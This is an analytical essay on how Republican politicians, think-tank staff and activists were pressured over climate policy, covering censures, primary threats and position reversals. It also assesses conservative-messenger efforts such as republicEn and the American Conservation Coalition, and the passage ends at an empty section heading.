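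The Taxpayer Protection Pledge is older and broader. Grover Norquist's group, Americans for Tax Reform, asks candidates for federal and state office to sign it. The group's *Pledge Signers* describes it as a written commitment "to oppose any and all tax increases." The pledge does not mention climate, but a carbon tax is a new tax, so its sponsor has to persuade people that cuts to other taxes offset it. The group also holds regular meetings of conservative organizations, which in Washington have included congressional leaders, think tanks and lobbyists, according to *Americans for Tax Reform (ATR)*, a page on DeSmog, a site critical of the group. Staff members and scholars do not sign pledges, but their current and possible future employers attend meetings like these.

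### County censures and primary challenges

Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina began working with John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a climate bill in October 2009. In November the Charleston County Republican Party censured Graham. Fifty of the 104 members of its executive committee approved the censure in a unanimous voice vote, and the chairwoman, Lin Bennett, called it "an effort to get his attention," according to Salon (2009). She told the Associated Press that cap and trade was the last straw.

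The resolution also complained about Graham's vote for TARP, his remarks about opponents of immigration reform and his habit of working with Democrats, as Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *S. Carolina rift highlights debate about GOP's future* (2009) reported. These complaints were much like the ones Inglis faced. Republicans in Greenville County, in Inglis's district, had censured Graham in 2007 over immigration alone. The Lexington County party censured him in January 2010 by 13 votes to 7. Some members there complained that the censure was not on the agenda and that others had already gone home, according to CBS News' *S.C. County GOP Censures Lindsey Graham*.

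The Lexington censure could not remove Graham from office, but it asked the state party to withdraw its support for him. Newsday's *SC county GOP censures Republican Sen. Graham* reported that experts expected no lasting effect. Charleston Republicans censured him again, by 39 votes to 32, less than a month before his 2014 primary. He won that primary with more than half the vote, avoiding a runoff. But he had abandoned the climate bill in 2010, so his win is weak evidence of what would have happened to a senator who had gone on to pass it.

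Primary challenges were the more serious threat. The Anchorage Daily News reported that Republicans who backed climate legislation stopped receiving donations or faced a challenger. Tim Phillips, the president of Americans for Prosperity, said that some Republicans had advertised their support for green energy until 2010 but then stopped. He attributed this partly to polling and partly to "the visceral example of what happened to their colleagues."

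Phillips made the threat in public several times. In 2011 he said that a Republican who bought into green energy did so "at your political peril," a remark that DeSmog's *Timothy R. Phillips* traces to the journalist Coral Davenport. In a PBS interview, published as *Tim Phillips* (Breslow, 2012), he stood by the remark and added, "we've worked hard to make that so, by the way." But he denied trying to scare anyone and said he wanted members to hear steadily from unhappy constituents through calls, letters and rallies.

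Phillips had reasons to exaggerate. His group depended on donors, and a reputation for ending careers would please them and save the group the money it would take to defeat legislators. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill could not easily check how much of the threat was bluff.

Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana, a six-term Republican, lost his 2012 primary to Richard Mourdock, a Tea Party candidate, after conservative super PACs opposed him. Lugar had spoken publicly about his climate concerns and backed a regional cap-and-trade program. He told the reporters that people had used his climate views to help defeat him and that other Republicans were "very sensitive to that possibility," but he also said there were other reasons for his loss.

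### Politicians who changed their position

Mark Kirk of Illinois disowned his vote for Waxman-Markey when he ran for the Senate. He attributed his change of mind to "the personal and political collapse of Al Gore," according to KUNC's *The Wilting Climate Change Debate* (2011). Gore's reputation mattered to a politician who did not want Republican voters to associate him with Gore, though it has no bearing on how carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere or whether cap and trade works.

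Representative Fred Upton of Michigan was trying to become chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, not to save his seat. Fellow House Republicans would choose the chairman, and his rival, Joe Barton of Texas, mocked the idea that people were changing the climate. Upton had once called climate change "a serious problem" and had cosponsored a bill to promote efficient light bulbs. After the 2010 election, he deleted references to climate change from his website. He said he accepted the record temperatures, but "I do not say that it's man-made." He got the chairmanship and was soon working with Inhofe on a bill to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating greenhouse gases.

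John McCain gradually backed away from climate policy. By 2010, when he faced a primary challenger himself, he was insisting that he had never supported capping emissions "at a certain level," according to *Why Climate Deniers Are Their Own Worst Nightmares*, a critical commentary by the historian Oreskes. In 2017 he said he still thought climate change was happening, but by then he blamed President Obama, who had turned to regulation after Congress failed to act, for ruling "by edict."

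When Newt Gingrich ran for president, he had to explain the sofa advertisement he had made with Nancy Pelosi. He called it "the dumbest single thing I've done in the last few years," according to CBS News' *Gingrich kills chapter on climate change in upcoming book*. By the end of 2011, days before the Iowa caucuses, he had also changed his position on cap and trade and taken back an earlier statement about the "wealth of scientific data" on warming.

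Politicians rarely say that pressure changed their minds, and none of these four did. Gingrich and Upton each changed what they said while competing for a post that other Republicans would award, so pressure is the most likely explanation for them. McCain's complaint about Obama may have been sincere, but it cannot explain why McCain was already retreating in 2010, three years before Obama announced that he would act without Congress.

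### What happened to scholars and think-tank staff

Gingrich's reversal also wasted a good deal of work by Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University and an evangelical Christian married to a pastor. Gingrich and Terry Maple, a former zoo director, were editing a book of essays on business and the environment. Maple, who had approached Hayhoe at a meeting of Republicans for Environmental Protection, invited her to write the opening chapter on the facts of climate change. He asked her to keep it optimistic, according to Grist.

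On December 19, 2011, the radio host Rush Limbaugh told his listeners that Hayhoe was "one of Newt's experts." Ten days later, a woman at a campaign stop in Carroll, Iowa, asked Newt Gingrich about the chapter Hayhoe had written for his book. "That's not going to be in the book," he said, and added that he had told the editors to kill it. Hayhoe learned of this from reporters and wrote on Twitter that she had spent more than 100 unpaid hours on the chapter.

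Climate was plainly the reason, since the chapter was about nothing else and Gingrich never said Hayhoe had got anything wrong. But he could not take away her job, and in January 2012 she was still an associate professor at Texas Tech and director of its Climate Science Center. A researcher on Gingrich's campaign staff would not have had a university job to return to. But she did get hate mail, which she told King in *Katharine Hayhoe Q&A* arrived every day.

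By contrast, the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago, alienated some of its funders by attacking belief in global warming. Heartland had long disputed that global warming was a crisis. In May 2012 it put up a billboard with a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down within a day and canceled similar ones featuring Osama bin Laden and Charles Manson, but it had already offended the insurance companies that paid for some of its work. State Farm and an association of Bermuda insurers were among the funders that reportedly withdrew their support, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

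Eli Lehrer, who ran Heartland's insurance program from Washington, said the billboard had made it impossible for him to stay, because insurers' business is risk and they believe warming is a risk. All but one of his team left with him. Their new organization, the R Street Institute, opened on June 1, 2012, with five employees and annual revenue of $700,000, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Eli Lehrer, the Policy Wonk* reported.

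Climate caused the split, but Heartland did not force the team out for accepting the science. The Washington staff had believed that warming was a genuine threat while working there, according to the Washington Examiner's *R Street Institute promotes quirky ‘conservative conservationism’*, and nobody had warned them about the billboard. Their immediate problem was that Heartland's campaign against climate science was driving away their donors. Liberal and environmental groups were also pressing those donors to leave, so the insurers' own thinking about risk was not the only reason the money moved. The episode shows that a conservative organization could also lose support for attacking climate science too crudely, at least when its funders were insurers.

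Jerry Taylor's departure from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is the hardest of the three to interpret. Taylor worked there from 1991 to 2014, rose to vice president and for years wrote talking points for climate skeptics. He told Lerner (2017), in *How a Professional Climate Change Denier Discovered the Lies and Decided*, that his doubts began after a television debate in which he claimed that the climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 forecasts were badly wrong. His opponent dared him to reread Hansen's testimony, and Taylor found that he had misdescribed it. He then argued instead that cutting emissions cost too much. Bob Litterman, who had managed risk at Goldman Sachs, later persuaded him that a sensible investor would insure against the worst outcomes rather than plan for the most likely one.

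Taylor told Skibell (2017), in *Ex-skeptic on the libertarian case for climate action*, that "there was not any space at Cato" for arguments in favor of a carbon tax. He left and founded the Niskanen Center, which tried to win Republicans over to climate action. He did not say that Cato had dismissed him.

Bradley (2019), a former ally of Taylor's, gives a different account in *Energy/Climate Statism for Fun and Profit*. He traces Taylor's departure from Cato to a fight in 2012, when the Koch brothers sought more control over Cato and Taylor sided with its founder against them. Bradley says that Taylor was angry and damaged by the fight, and that he took up climate because liberal foundations would pay for it. Bradley is openly hostile to Taylor and had quarreled with him. But he also reports that Cato's magazine *Regulation* printed two articles in favor of carbon pricing in the summer of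 2013, with Taylor's encouragement. Cato evidently had some room for the argument, though printing two outside economists is different from letting a vice president campaign for a tax.

Both accounts can be partly true. The Koch dispute may have weakened Taylor's ties to Cato, while climate gave him a reason to start a new think tank and brought him donors. He went from vice president of one think tank to president of another, so he lost mostly friendships and standing. His brother James had helped build Heartland's climate program. The brothers agreed not to discuss climate, and Taylor told Lerner that they did not spend many Thanksgivings together.

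Hayhoe had her university post, Lehrer had a team with a specialty, and Taylor had foundations willing to fund him. Their stories are known partly because they had these alternatives. A junior analyst who stopped writing about carbon taxes, or left for a job in another field, would not have drawn press coverage.

### Inhofe on Jay Faison's money

Money from outside the usual conservative donors could support Republicans on climate policy, but it also opened them to attack. In 2015 Jay Faison, a Republican businessman from North Carolina, announced that he would spend $175 million to promote conservative answers to climate change. Inhofe attacked the plan that June at Heartland's annual climate conference. He described Faison as "claiming to be a Republican" and compared him to Tom Steyer, a billionaire who funded Democrats. The New Republic's reporter summarized Inhofe's message as being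 that any Republican who accepted climate science was an "appeaser." The magazine quoted Inhofe himself as worrying that a few senators would see the money and think "maybe I'll appease them."

Bradley likewise accused Taylor of changing his views for money. The charge is hard to answer because someone who loses conservative funding over climate has to find other funding, and critics can then point to the new donor as the motive. Faison's party membership did not protect him from the accusation.

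### Whether the fear matched the danger

Taylor estimated in 2017, from private conversations with many Republicans in Congress, that 40 to 50 in the House and about ten in the Senate were troubled by their party's position and afraid to say so. He compared them to prisoners, with Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform and the Club for Growth, another group that spends money in Republican primaries, as the guards. Nobody can check his estimate, because the conversations were confidential, and the work of the organization he ran depended on there being such Republicans.

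The public record is at least consistent with what Taylor said about silence. In 2016 the House voted on a resolution declaring that a carbon tax would be "detrimental to American families and businesses." According to Media Matters' *Koch-funded groups mount PR and media campaign to fight carbon pricing*, no Republican voted against it, including any of the dozens of worried Republicans Taylor described. A member could, however, have voted for the resolution and still favored some other climate policy.

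Yet Taylor also told Lerner that Representatives Carlos Curbelo and Ryan Costello and Senator Rob Portman all ran as climate moderates in 2016 and "paid no political price." Curbelo's Florida district was competitive, so his case is less reassuring for a member from a district like Inglis's. Still, the three results show that Republicans were not always penalized for moderate positions on climate.

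In *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong asked state legislators about a gas tax proposal that would move the rate part of the way toward the level each of them preferred. About a quarter said they would vote no. Legislators who expected primary voters to punish them for compromising were more likely to refuse. In tests of voters, the punishment came from a subset who opposed the particular compromise, rather than from primary voters in general. A legislator who hears mostly from that subset may overestimate how many others agree.

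Congressional staff make a related mistake by underestimating their constituents' support for climate regulation. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior aides in 2016 and received 101 replies, from about a tenth of those they contacted. They asked the aides to estimate how many constituents supported each of five policies, including regulating carbon dioxide, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. The average aide thought only a minority wanted carbon dioxide regulated, but a majority did. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information gave less accurate estimates.

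The exact size of the error is uncertain because so few aides replied. A larger problem is that the result may not apply to Republicans in safe seats. The researchers compared the aides' guesses with the opinions of all constituents, but a member in a safe seat has to worry about the few who vote in the primary. An aide could misjudge opinion in the district and still be right that supporting climate policy would put the member at risk in a primary. To settle this, researchers would need to show Republican primary voters pairs of candidates who differ only on climate and measure how much support the pro-climate candidate loses, which neither study did.

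### Whether the party was following its voters

Phillips would say that members were right to be afraid, because Republican voters disliked climate policy and were entitled to representatives who opposed it. In the interview Breslow published, he said most large oil companies and utilities had accepted cap and trade because they could pass the cost on to customers, and that it failed because ordinary people objected to paying more for energy. Polling gives him some support. CBS News cited a 2011 Pew survey in which 43 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of conservatives said there was solid evidence of global warming, compared with 77 percent of Democrats. A Republican who proposed an energy tax was therefore asking most of the party's voters to pay to solve a problem they did not believe in.

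Some members also had local reasons to oppose climate policy and did not need to be threatened. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and John Barrasso of Wyoming represented coal states, where a carbon price would have put some of their constituents out of work.

However, Phillips has also claimed credit for what the voters believed. He told Davenport in 2011 that most people involved in Republican nominations were suspicious of the science, and added, "that's our influence." If he was right, the members who feared these voters had judged them correctly, and Americans for Prosperity had helped make the voters a threat. He may have been overstating his group's power again, since Obama's support for cap and trade probably turned many Republicans against it without the group's help.

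Taylor's own estimate suggests that pressure explains only part of House Republicans' opposition to climate policy. The 40 to 50 members he described as worried were about a fifth of the Republicans in the chamber, and the rest had given him no sign that they wanted to vote differently.

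## republicEn and the use of conservative messengers, from 2012

Inglis made climate policy his career while other Republicans were dropping it. He held fellowships at Harvard in 2011 and Duke University in 2012, according to republicEn's *Bob Inglis*. In Spokane Public Radio's *Conservative Bob Inglis' views about climate change got him voted out of* (2026), he recalled that a foundation approached him after his defeat and called him "an unusual zoo animal," an actual conservative who said climate change was real. He did not name the foundation. Critics often complain that liberal foundations pay for conservative climate work.

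On July 10, 2012, Inglis launched the Energy and Enterprise Initiative, part of the Center for Climate Change Communication at George Mason University in Virginia. His co-founder, Alex Bozmoski, had worked on several Republican campaigns, developed clean-energy projects in East Africa and earned a master's degree in environmental management at Oxford, according to republicEn's *Alex Bozmoski*. R Street (2012), the think tank that Eli Lehrer's team had opened a few weeks earlier, welcomed the initiative as an ally. Both groups wanted to end all federal fuel subsidies, and the initiative also wanted a revenue-neutral tax on the damage each fuel causes.

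Inglis started with people outside Congress. He wanted to find college Republicans, young evangelicals and members of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Building Community with Free Enterprise* (2012) quoted him as saying they "might just start a parade that elected officials could lead."

In November 2014, days after Republicans won control of the Senate, the initiative renamed its public campaign republicEn. It promised members training, materials and staff support for recruiting others and holding local events, according to the Energy and Enterprise Initiative's *E&EI Launches the RepublicEn Community for Energy Optimists*. A page called "Are You En?" carried short profiles of supporters, each with a sentence on why they had joined. Inglis said conservatives who accepted climate science had lacked a home.

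### Why a conservative should make the case

Inglis thinks many conservatives reject climate science without considering the evidence, because they dislike the people asking them to believe it and what those people want to do about it. Al Gore's support had once been enough to put Inglis himself off. Timothy Wirth, a former Democratic senator from Colorado, gave a similar explanation in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018): to be interested in climate change "means you're supporting Al Gore." John Curtis, then a Republican representative from Utah, said that when conservatives hear the word "climate," "their chest tightens," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*.

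If Inglis is right, more evidence from a Democrat or an environmental group will persuade few conservatives. They should be more open to a speaker they trust, and they have less reason to fight the science if they find the remedy acceptable. The Spokesman-Review reported that in Spokane in April 2026, Inglis therefore cited his Christian values, his opposition to abortion and his 92 percent rating from the American Conservative Union as credentials. He then proposed a free-enterprise remedy instead of regulation.

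The conservatives he persuades are supposed to persuade politicians in turn. republicEn told supporters that calls for a climate policy "must come from the ground up" and that Republican members of Congress would act once they saw an interest in doing so.

Silence among conservatives makes this work harder. Inglis told Van Boven and his colleagues about a talk he gave to House Republicans in Utah, where winter air pollution in Salt Lake City had given them a reason to care. He could see them thinking, but nobody asked a question. He said they expected "a loudmouth in the crowd" to attack anyone who raised a hand, although several told him privately that something had to be done. A group with visible members could make others less afraid to speak.

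### Experiments with party labels

The messenger effect is the change in how people receive a claim when it comes from someone they regard as one of their own. In 2014 Van Boven and colleagues tested the related effect of party labels on a national panel of 1,056 people. Each person read about a plan to price carbon, through either cap and trade or a revenue-neutral carbon tax. Some read that House Democrats had proposed the plan and Republicans opposed it, and others read the reverse. Everyone then rated their support for the plan from −3 to +3.

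Republicans rated the plans −0.07 on average when Democrats had proposed them and 0.67 when Republicans had. Democrats rated Democratic plans 1.45 and Republican ones 0.85. A Republican label therefore moved Republicans from neutral to mildly favorable and left the two parties' ratings close together.

This supports Inglis's view of the messenger but not his view of the message. People in general slightly preferred the carbon tax to cap and trade, but Republicans did not favor it more strongly than Democrats did, even though the tax swap was written to suit conservative principles.

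Participants in the experiment also read that House Republicans had proposed the plan over Democratic opposition. Inglis lacked that party backing in 2009, when his party's leaders ignored his bill and one of his two cosponsors was a Democrat. The experiment is therefore evidence that Republicans will follow their party, but not that they will follow one Republican who lacks its support.

Participants also guessed that the average Republican would rate the Democratic plans at −0.82, far below the true figure. Statistical analysis suggested that people followed their party partly because they expected others in it to do so. That fits what Inglis saw in Utah, although this kind of analysis cannot prove that people formed those expectations before their own views.

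Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, found the same influence of party labels on support for a climate policy, including in a preregistered second study of 1,178 people. Believing in climate change did not weaken the effect, and people who knew more about the policy were more divided by party. If that holds generally, teaching Republicans the science will not by itself win their support for a policy that Democrats sponsor.

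Conservative-sounding arguments may not be enough without a trusted speaker. Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, presented climate change as a matter of national security, human rights or the environment. They found no overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, and some evidence that such framing could make it seem less important to Republicans. They tested wording rather than messengers, so their result does not contradict the other experiments, but it is a reason to doubt that a national security argument will win over conservatives.

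### The 2019 advertisements

Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested conservative messengers outside the laboratory and reported the results in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2021). The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, describes their method.

The researchers chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly divided the ZIP codes in each into two groups. From July 19 to August 20, 2019, they ran online ads in only one group. The ads were videos by Inglis, Katharine Hayhoe, Jerry Taylor and Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general. Keys talked about military bases at risk from rising seas, and Inglis argued that climate action does not have to mean bigger government. Grist reported that an advertising company aimed the videos at conservatives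 whose views on climate were in the middle of the range. People in the treatment group received about seven videos on average.

The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterward, half of them in each group of ZIP codes. The second survey included 540 Republicans and 418 Democrats.

| Share who said that global warming | Republicans without ads | Republicans with ads | Democrats without ads | Democrats with ads |
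|---|---|---|---|---|
| is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| has human causes | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |

The ads seemed to have their largest effect on whether Republicans thought global warming would harm future generations. Of those who received the ads, 41 percent thought it would, compared with 25 percent of those who did not. Grist also reported that worry rose 13 points among Republicans, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that the importance conservatives gave the issue rose 11 points.

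These are large changes for a month of online advertising, but the sample included only 540 Republicans. If half were in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight points, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence on its own. The gap on future generations is much stronger evidence.

It is less clear whether the conservative speakers caused the change, because every ad featured one of them and the researchers could not compare Inglis with a Democrat making the same argument. Seven climate ads might have had some effect whoever the speakers were. Democrats had little reason to see Inglis or Keys as one of their own, yet their views shifted by six and nine points, almost as much as Republicans' views did on the same questions. The researchers, however, attributed the overall result mainly to changes among Republicans.

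The study also did not test the ads in heavily Republican districts, whose voters matter most to a Republican in a safe seat. Goldberg said he chose politically mixed districts because people who live among neighbors with different views are easier to persuade. The researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted, and they warned that changing people's beliefs does not always change which policies they support. For Inglis's method to work in Congress, persuaded Republicans would have to remember the message, care enough to contact their representative and still care at the next primary.

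The study also does not show how speaking out affects the messenger's career. Keys had retired, Inglis had already lost his seat, Hayhoe worked for a university and Taylor ran his own think tank. None of the four risked a job in Republican politics by appearing in the videos, whereas a serving congressional aide would have.

### A small staff and a busy speaker

republicEn is still a project of the George Mason center. A project inside a university does not file a tax return of its own, as an independent charity would, so outsiders have no simple way to learn its budget. Its staff is clearly small, since its newsletters and web pages from 2025 and 2026 name about half a dozen people besides its advisers. It reportedly has more than 12,000 members. In May 2026 republicEn said it was about to pass 50,000 followers on Facebook and had just over 640 on LinkedIn. Following a page takes one click,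 so these figures say little about how many conservatives would defend a carbon tax at a party meeting.

Much of republicEn's work is sending Inglis to talk to people. In July 2025, according to the group, he spoke to a conservative club in Urbandale, Iowa, and had video calls with Republican members of the Florida House. Its outreach worker in Utah works with volunteers from Citizens' Climate Lobby, a group that campaigns for a price on carbon. The staff also produce a weekly news review and a podcast, *The EcoRight Speaks*, named after the term that conservative climate and conservation groups use for themselves.

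In April 2026, Inglis spoke to a class at Gonzaga University, to the Spokane Young Republicans and at the University of Idaho. He still wants the tax swap and import charge from his 2009 bill, and he says the Congressional Budget Office found that such a swap would leave the bottom 70 percent better off. He explained the effect with paper and plastic plates. Both would cost more, but the price of plastic plates would rise further because they are made from oil and gas. A shopper with a bigger paycheck would then choose paper to save money, without being ordered to.

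Inglis had also added arguments for people who do not accept the science. He told the Young Republicans that environmentalism used to mean stopping things but now means building power plants, which requires faster permits and small nuclear reactors. He warned that China would win the race for clean energy technology if Americans kept "burning rocks." A Republican can agree with these arguments without believing that carbon dioxide is dangerous, and so avoid the position that Inglis thinks did him the most lasting damage.

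About ten people came. Jackson Dines, the group's 20-year-old vice chair, complained to The Spokesman-Review that in the Republican Party "it's one side or the other." He cited Trump's talk of a hoax as one example and wanted a "happy middle." Amanda McFarland, 38, had once believed the gravest climate warnings but now suspected that some conservation was "a tactic to control." She wanted both sides to agree on the facts and was willing for Republicans to embrace environmentalism if they needed to. She had heard a conservative messenger and was at least interested, but neither she nor Dines endorsed a carbon tax in the interviews.

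Inglis told Spokane Public Radio that the main obstacle was trust. A politician who proposes a carbon tax has to promise to cut another tax, and Inglis thinks most people now doubt such promises. A trusted speaker can ease that doubt only if listeners also trust the Congress that would write the law.

### Jobs and company for conservatives who spoke out

republicEn gave some conservatives paid work on climate. Chelsea Henderson, who edits its news and hosts the podcast, had advised Senator John Warner while he was trying to pass climate legislation, according to Mason 4C's *Chelsea Henderson*. Mason 4C's *Price Atkinson* describes another hire, who had been Inglis's communications director throughout his second period in Congress. Atkinson later ran communications for Inglis again, this time at republicEn.

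Bozmoski used his experience at republicEn to move up within climate work. He became a vice president at DEPLOY/US, a nonprofit that passes money to groups working on climate across the political spectrum, according to Atlantic Council's *Alexander Bozmoski*. He also joined the board of Citizens' Climate Lobby. Atkinson later became an adviser to republicEn.

None of the three went from republicEn to a job with a Republican officeholder, as far as their published biographies show, though they may not have wanted one. A young conservative weighing the risks would learn from their examples that climate groups can offer a career, but not whether a Republican office would hire someone who had worked for one. In any case, republicEn could employ only a handful of people.

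The group did not pay members who kept their jobs elsewhere, but it connected them with other supporters. Henderson manages the EcoRight Leadership Council, made up of professionals who promote the group's ideas. Supporters could also appear on the website or join an online conference for conservatives that Citizens' Climate Lobby held in April 2026, where the organizers listed Inglis as a speaker. Such connections may partly replace the professional contacts a person loses by speaking out, but no one has measured whether they lead to jobs.

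Inglis received the most public recognition. In 2015 the John F. Kennedy Library Foundation gave him its Profile in Courage Award for changing his position on climate despite the risk to his career. He appeared in the documentary *Merchants of Doubt* and held another fellowship, at the University of Chicago. In 2016 *Politico* ranked him and Hayhoe together at number 46 on its list of 50 people changing American politics, according to Mason 4C's *republicEn*.

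Much of this attention did little to reassure ambitious Republicans. Inglis told Van Boven and his colleagues that Democrats often praised him because his defeat confirmed their low opinion of conservatives. An award from a foundation named for a Democratic president also sustained the story that climate had ended his career. He knows this makes him an awkward recruiter. He told Spokane Public Radio that he is "the worst commercial for this" because listeners see a man who was cut off from his tribe.

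### Whether the project has worked

Robert Bradley, the free-market writer who later criticized Jerry Taylor, called Inglis's work a "futile crusade" when republicEn started. In *RepublicEn or RepublicEnron?*, Bradley (2014) argued that a person who wanted to tax carbon dioxide and give the government a new source of revenue was not a free-market Republican. He compared Inglis to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, because Enron had supported regulating carbon dioxide. He wrote that Republican voters had repeatedly rejected such policies and cited Inglis's defeat as an example, though he gave the wrong year for it.

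Inglis answers the charge that he is no conservative by pointing out that Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, preferred taxing pollution to regulating it. Inglis's plan would also return the revenue by cutting payroll taxes. Bradley would reply that Congress cannot be trusted to do so, and Inglis now admits that most voters have doubts about that too.

Bradley has more evidence for his claim that the project is futile. In 2016, nearly four years after it began, no House Republican voted against the resolution condemning a carbon tax. Jeff Flake, the most prominent Republican to propose a carbon tax in the following years, had already supported the idea in 2009 and was about to leave the Senate when he did. By 2021 more than 50 Republicans had joined the Conservative Climate Caucus that Curtis founded, which suggests that they could discuss climate change more openly. But Curtis wanted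 cleaner fossil fuels and more natural gas exports, and joining his caucus did not commit anyone to a tax.

Inglis would say that public opinion has to change before members of Congress do. A staff of about half a dozen could hardly have reversed a national party's position in a few years, so the lack of sponsors does not prove that the method fails. But supporters could make the same excuse after almost any number of years. A fairer test would be whether Republicans in districts where republicEn has worked hardest, such as those in Utah, become more willing to support a carbon price than Republicans elsewhere. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the group works where it already has supporters.

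### Trump and the endorsement of Harris

Inglis has also given Republicans a reason to distrust him that is unrelated to climate policy. In September 2024 he told Charleston City Paper (2024) that Trump was "a clear and present danger to the republic" and that he would vote for Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate. He was the first prominent Republican in South Carolina to do so. LittleSis, an online database of political and business connections, lists him as a director of the organization behind Republican Voters Against Trump.

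He said he hoped a defeat for Trump would bring the party back to free trade and limited government, but Trump won. Scott Huffmon, a political scientist at Winthrop University, had told the paper that Republicans outside Trump's movement were now called RINOs, or Republicans in name only, and that such endorsements would probably reach only the more traditional part of the party. By republicEn's own logic, someone many Republicans no longer regard as one of them should be less able to persuade them.

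Inglis called Republicans' response to his endorsement of Harris "mostly positive," according to Statehouse Report's *GOP'S Inglis calls response to Harris endorsement 'mostly positive'*. He said some called him a RINO, but others he had not expected to hear from thanked him. Republican groups have also continued to invite him. Besides the Young Republicans in Spokane, he spoke in 2026 to members of the Darlington County party in South Carolina, according to republicEn. These invitations show that some local Republicans will still listen, though republicEn reports only the meetings that took place, not the groups that turned him down.

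The 2019 experiment cannot show how much the endorsement damaged him, because it took place five years earlier and did not measure his effect separately from the other three speakers' effects. He may still persuade conservatives who share his doubts about Trump, but republicEn would probably do better to send someone else to speak to Trump supporters.

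## The American Conservation Coalition and other youth groups, from 2017

Benji Backer and several other college students founded the American Conservation Coalition in June 2017. Unlike Inglis, who had begun organizing conservatives after losing his seat in Congress, they held no office or senior job that they could lose.

Backer was in his first year at the University of Washington and already had a long record in the party. He volunteered for John McCain's presidential campaign at the age of ten and later made more than 22,000 phone calls for Republicans, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative critic of the coalition. At school in Wisconsin, he argued with his teachers in defense of Governor Scott Walker, who was fighting the teachers' unions. He wrote an article about those arguments that got him invited to the Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC), a large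 annual gathering of activists, where he spoke at 16. He told Grist in 2018 that the other young people he met at such events did not want to talk about gay marriage but "all really cared about the environment."

### From volunteers to a budget of millions

In spring 2018 the coalition had 32 people organizing in 21 states, according to Grist. Nearly all of them must have been volunteers, because the coalition's tax filings for that year show only $652 in pay. In April 2019 Backer sent a congressional committee a written statement claiming representatives on more than 120 campuses (*Statement of Mr. Benji Backer*, 2019). By September he claimed 180 (*Testimony of Benjamin Backer*, 2019). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These college conservatives say climate change is real* (2020) reported 220 in summer 2020.

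The coalition later counted branches and members instead of campuses. On its sixth birthday, it claimed 100 branches and over 20,000 activists (American Conservation Coalition, 2023). InfluenceWatch gives 50 branches and 40,000 members for the same year, so both sets of numbers are best treated as rough. According to the coalition's *ACC Reaches 100,000 Grassroots Members in 2025* (2026), membership rose from about 60,000 at the end of 2024 to 100,000 a year later. The coalition called 100,000 "ultimately an arbitrary number." People can sign up through a form on its website, so some members may have done little else.

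The coalition's income is better evidence of growth. It has two legal arms, a charity and an advocacy group that can lobby more freely. Together they took in about $373,000 in 2018. In 2024 the charity took in $5.1 million and spent $4.1 million, according to Impala's *AMERICAN CONSERVATION COALITION INC*. ProPublica's *American Conservation Coalition Action Inc* shows another $1.23 million in revenue for the advocacy group. The total was about 17 times the 2018 figure, or somewhat less if one arm gave money to the other.

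### Dropping the carbon price

On its website in September 2017, the coalition called for "a carbon pricing policy" that would be fair to businesses and citizens and cut ineffective regulations. Backer also ran a political committee that supported a carbon price in Washington state.

On October 9, Grover Norquist, the sponsor of the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, named the coalition on Twitter as the latest "conservative" group pushing a carbon tax (the quotation marks are his). He added that "raising taxes isn't free market or conservative." The Washington Examiner's *Carbon tax war among conservatives heats up* described him and his allies as criticizing several groups, not only the students, for pushing a carbon tax while Congress was discussing tax reform.

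The coalition removed the passage about carbon pricing from its website. By spring 2018 Backer was describing the coalition as neutral on a carbon tax, which he had once supported. That August the coalition published an article called "Let's Stay Away from the Carbon Tax Debate." Its neutrality ended a year later, when Danielle Butcher, its chief operating officer, argued in a newspaper that a carbon price was "a form of government intervention" and would probably never win a political consensus. In October 2019 the coalition called a new carbon tax bill by Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican it had endorsed the year before, "doomed legislation." InfluenceWatch preserves the original text and traces these changes.

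Norquist's rebuke may have prompted the first change, since it came within weeks of the old text. Backer's explanation was that such policies are too polarizing. The two explanations are hard to separate, because attacks from people like Norquist helped make the tax polarizing. But Norquist's rebuke can't fully explain the articles of 2018 and 2019, which responded to new carbon tax bills that had little chance of passing.

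Instead of the tax, the coalition asked for lower taxes on clean-energy investment, more nuclear power, and research into batteries and into capturing carbon dioxide from smokestacks. It accepted natural gas as a bridge away from coal. It also changed how it talked about climate. Backer told Grist that anyone who tries to discuss climate change will "lose 80 percent of conservatives," because the subject makes them think of the far left and Al Gore. Sierra Club's *College Republicans Want Their Party to Confront Climate Change* reports that one of the coalition's blog posts suggested members talk about the decline of bees instead of doomsday scenarios at the kitchen table.

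Yet Backer publicly accepted the science. He testified beside the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg at a House hearing in September 2019, where he called climate change one of humanity's greatest challenges and told President Trump that climate science was "not a hoax." Inglis believed that saying much the same thing damaged him more than any other heresy, but the party did not shut Backer out. This is some evidence that a conservative could accept the science more safely than propose the tax, but it is limited because Backer had no primary voters to face and was speaking ten years after Inglis.

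### What the coalition gained and gave up

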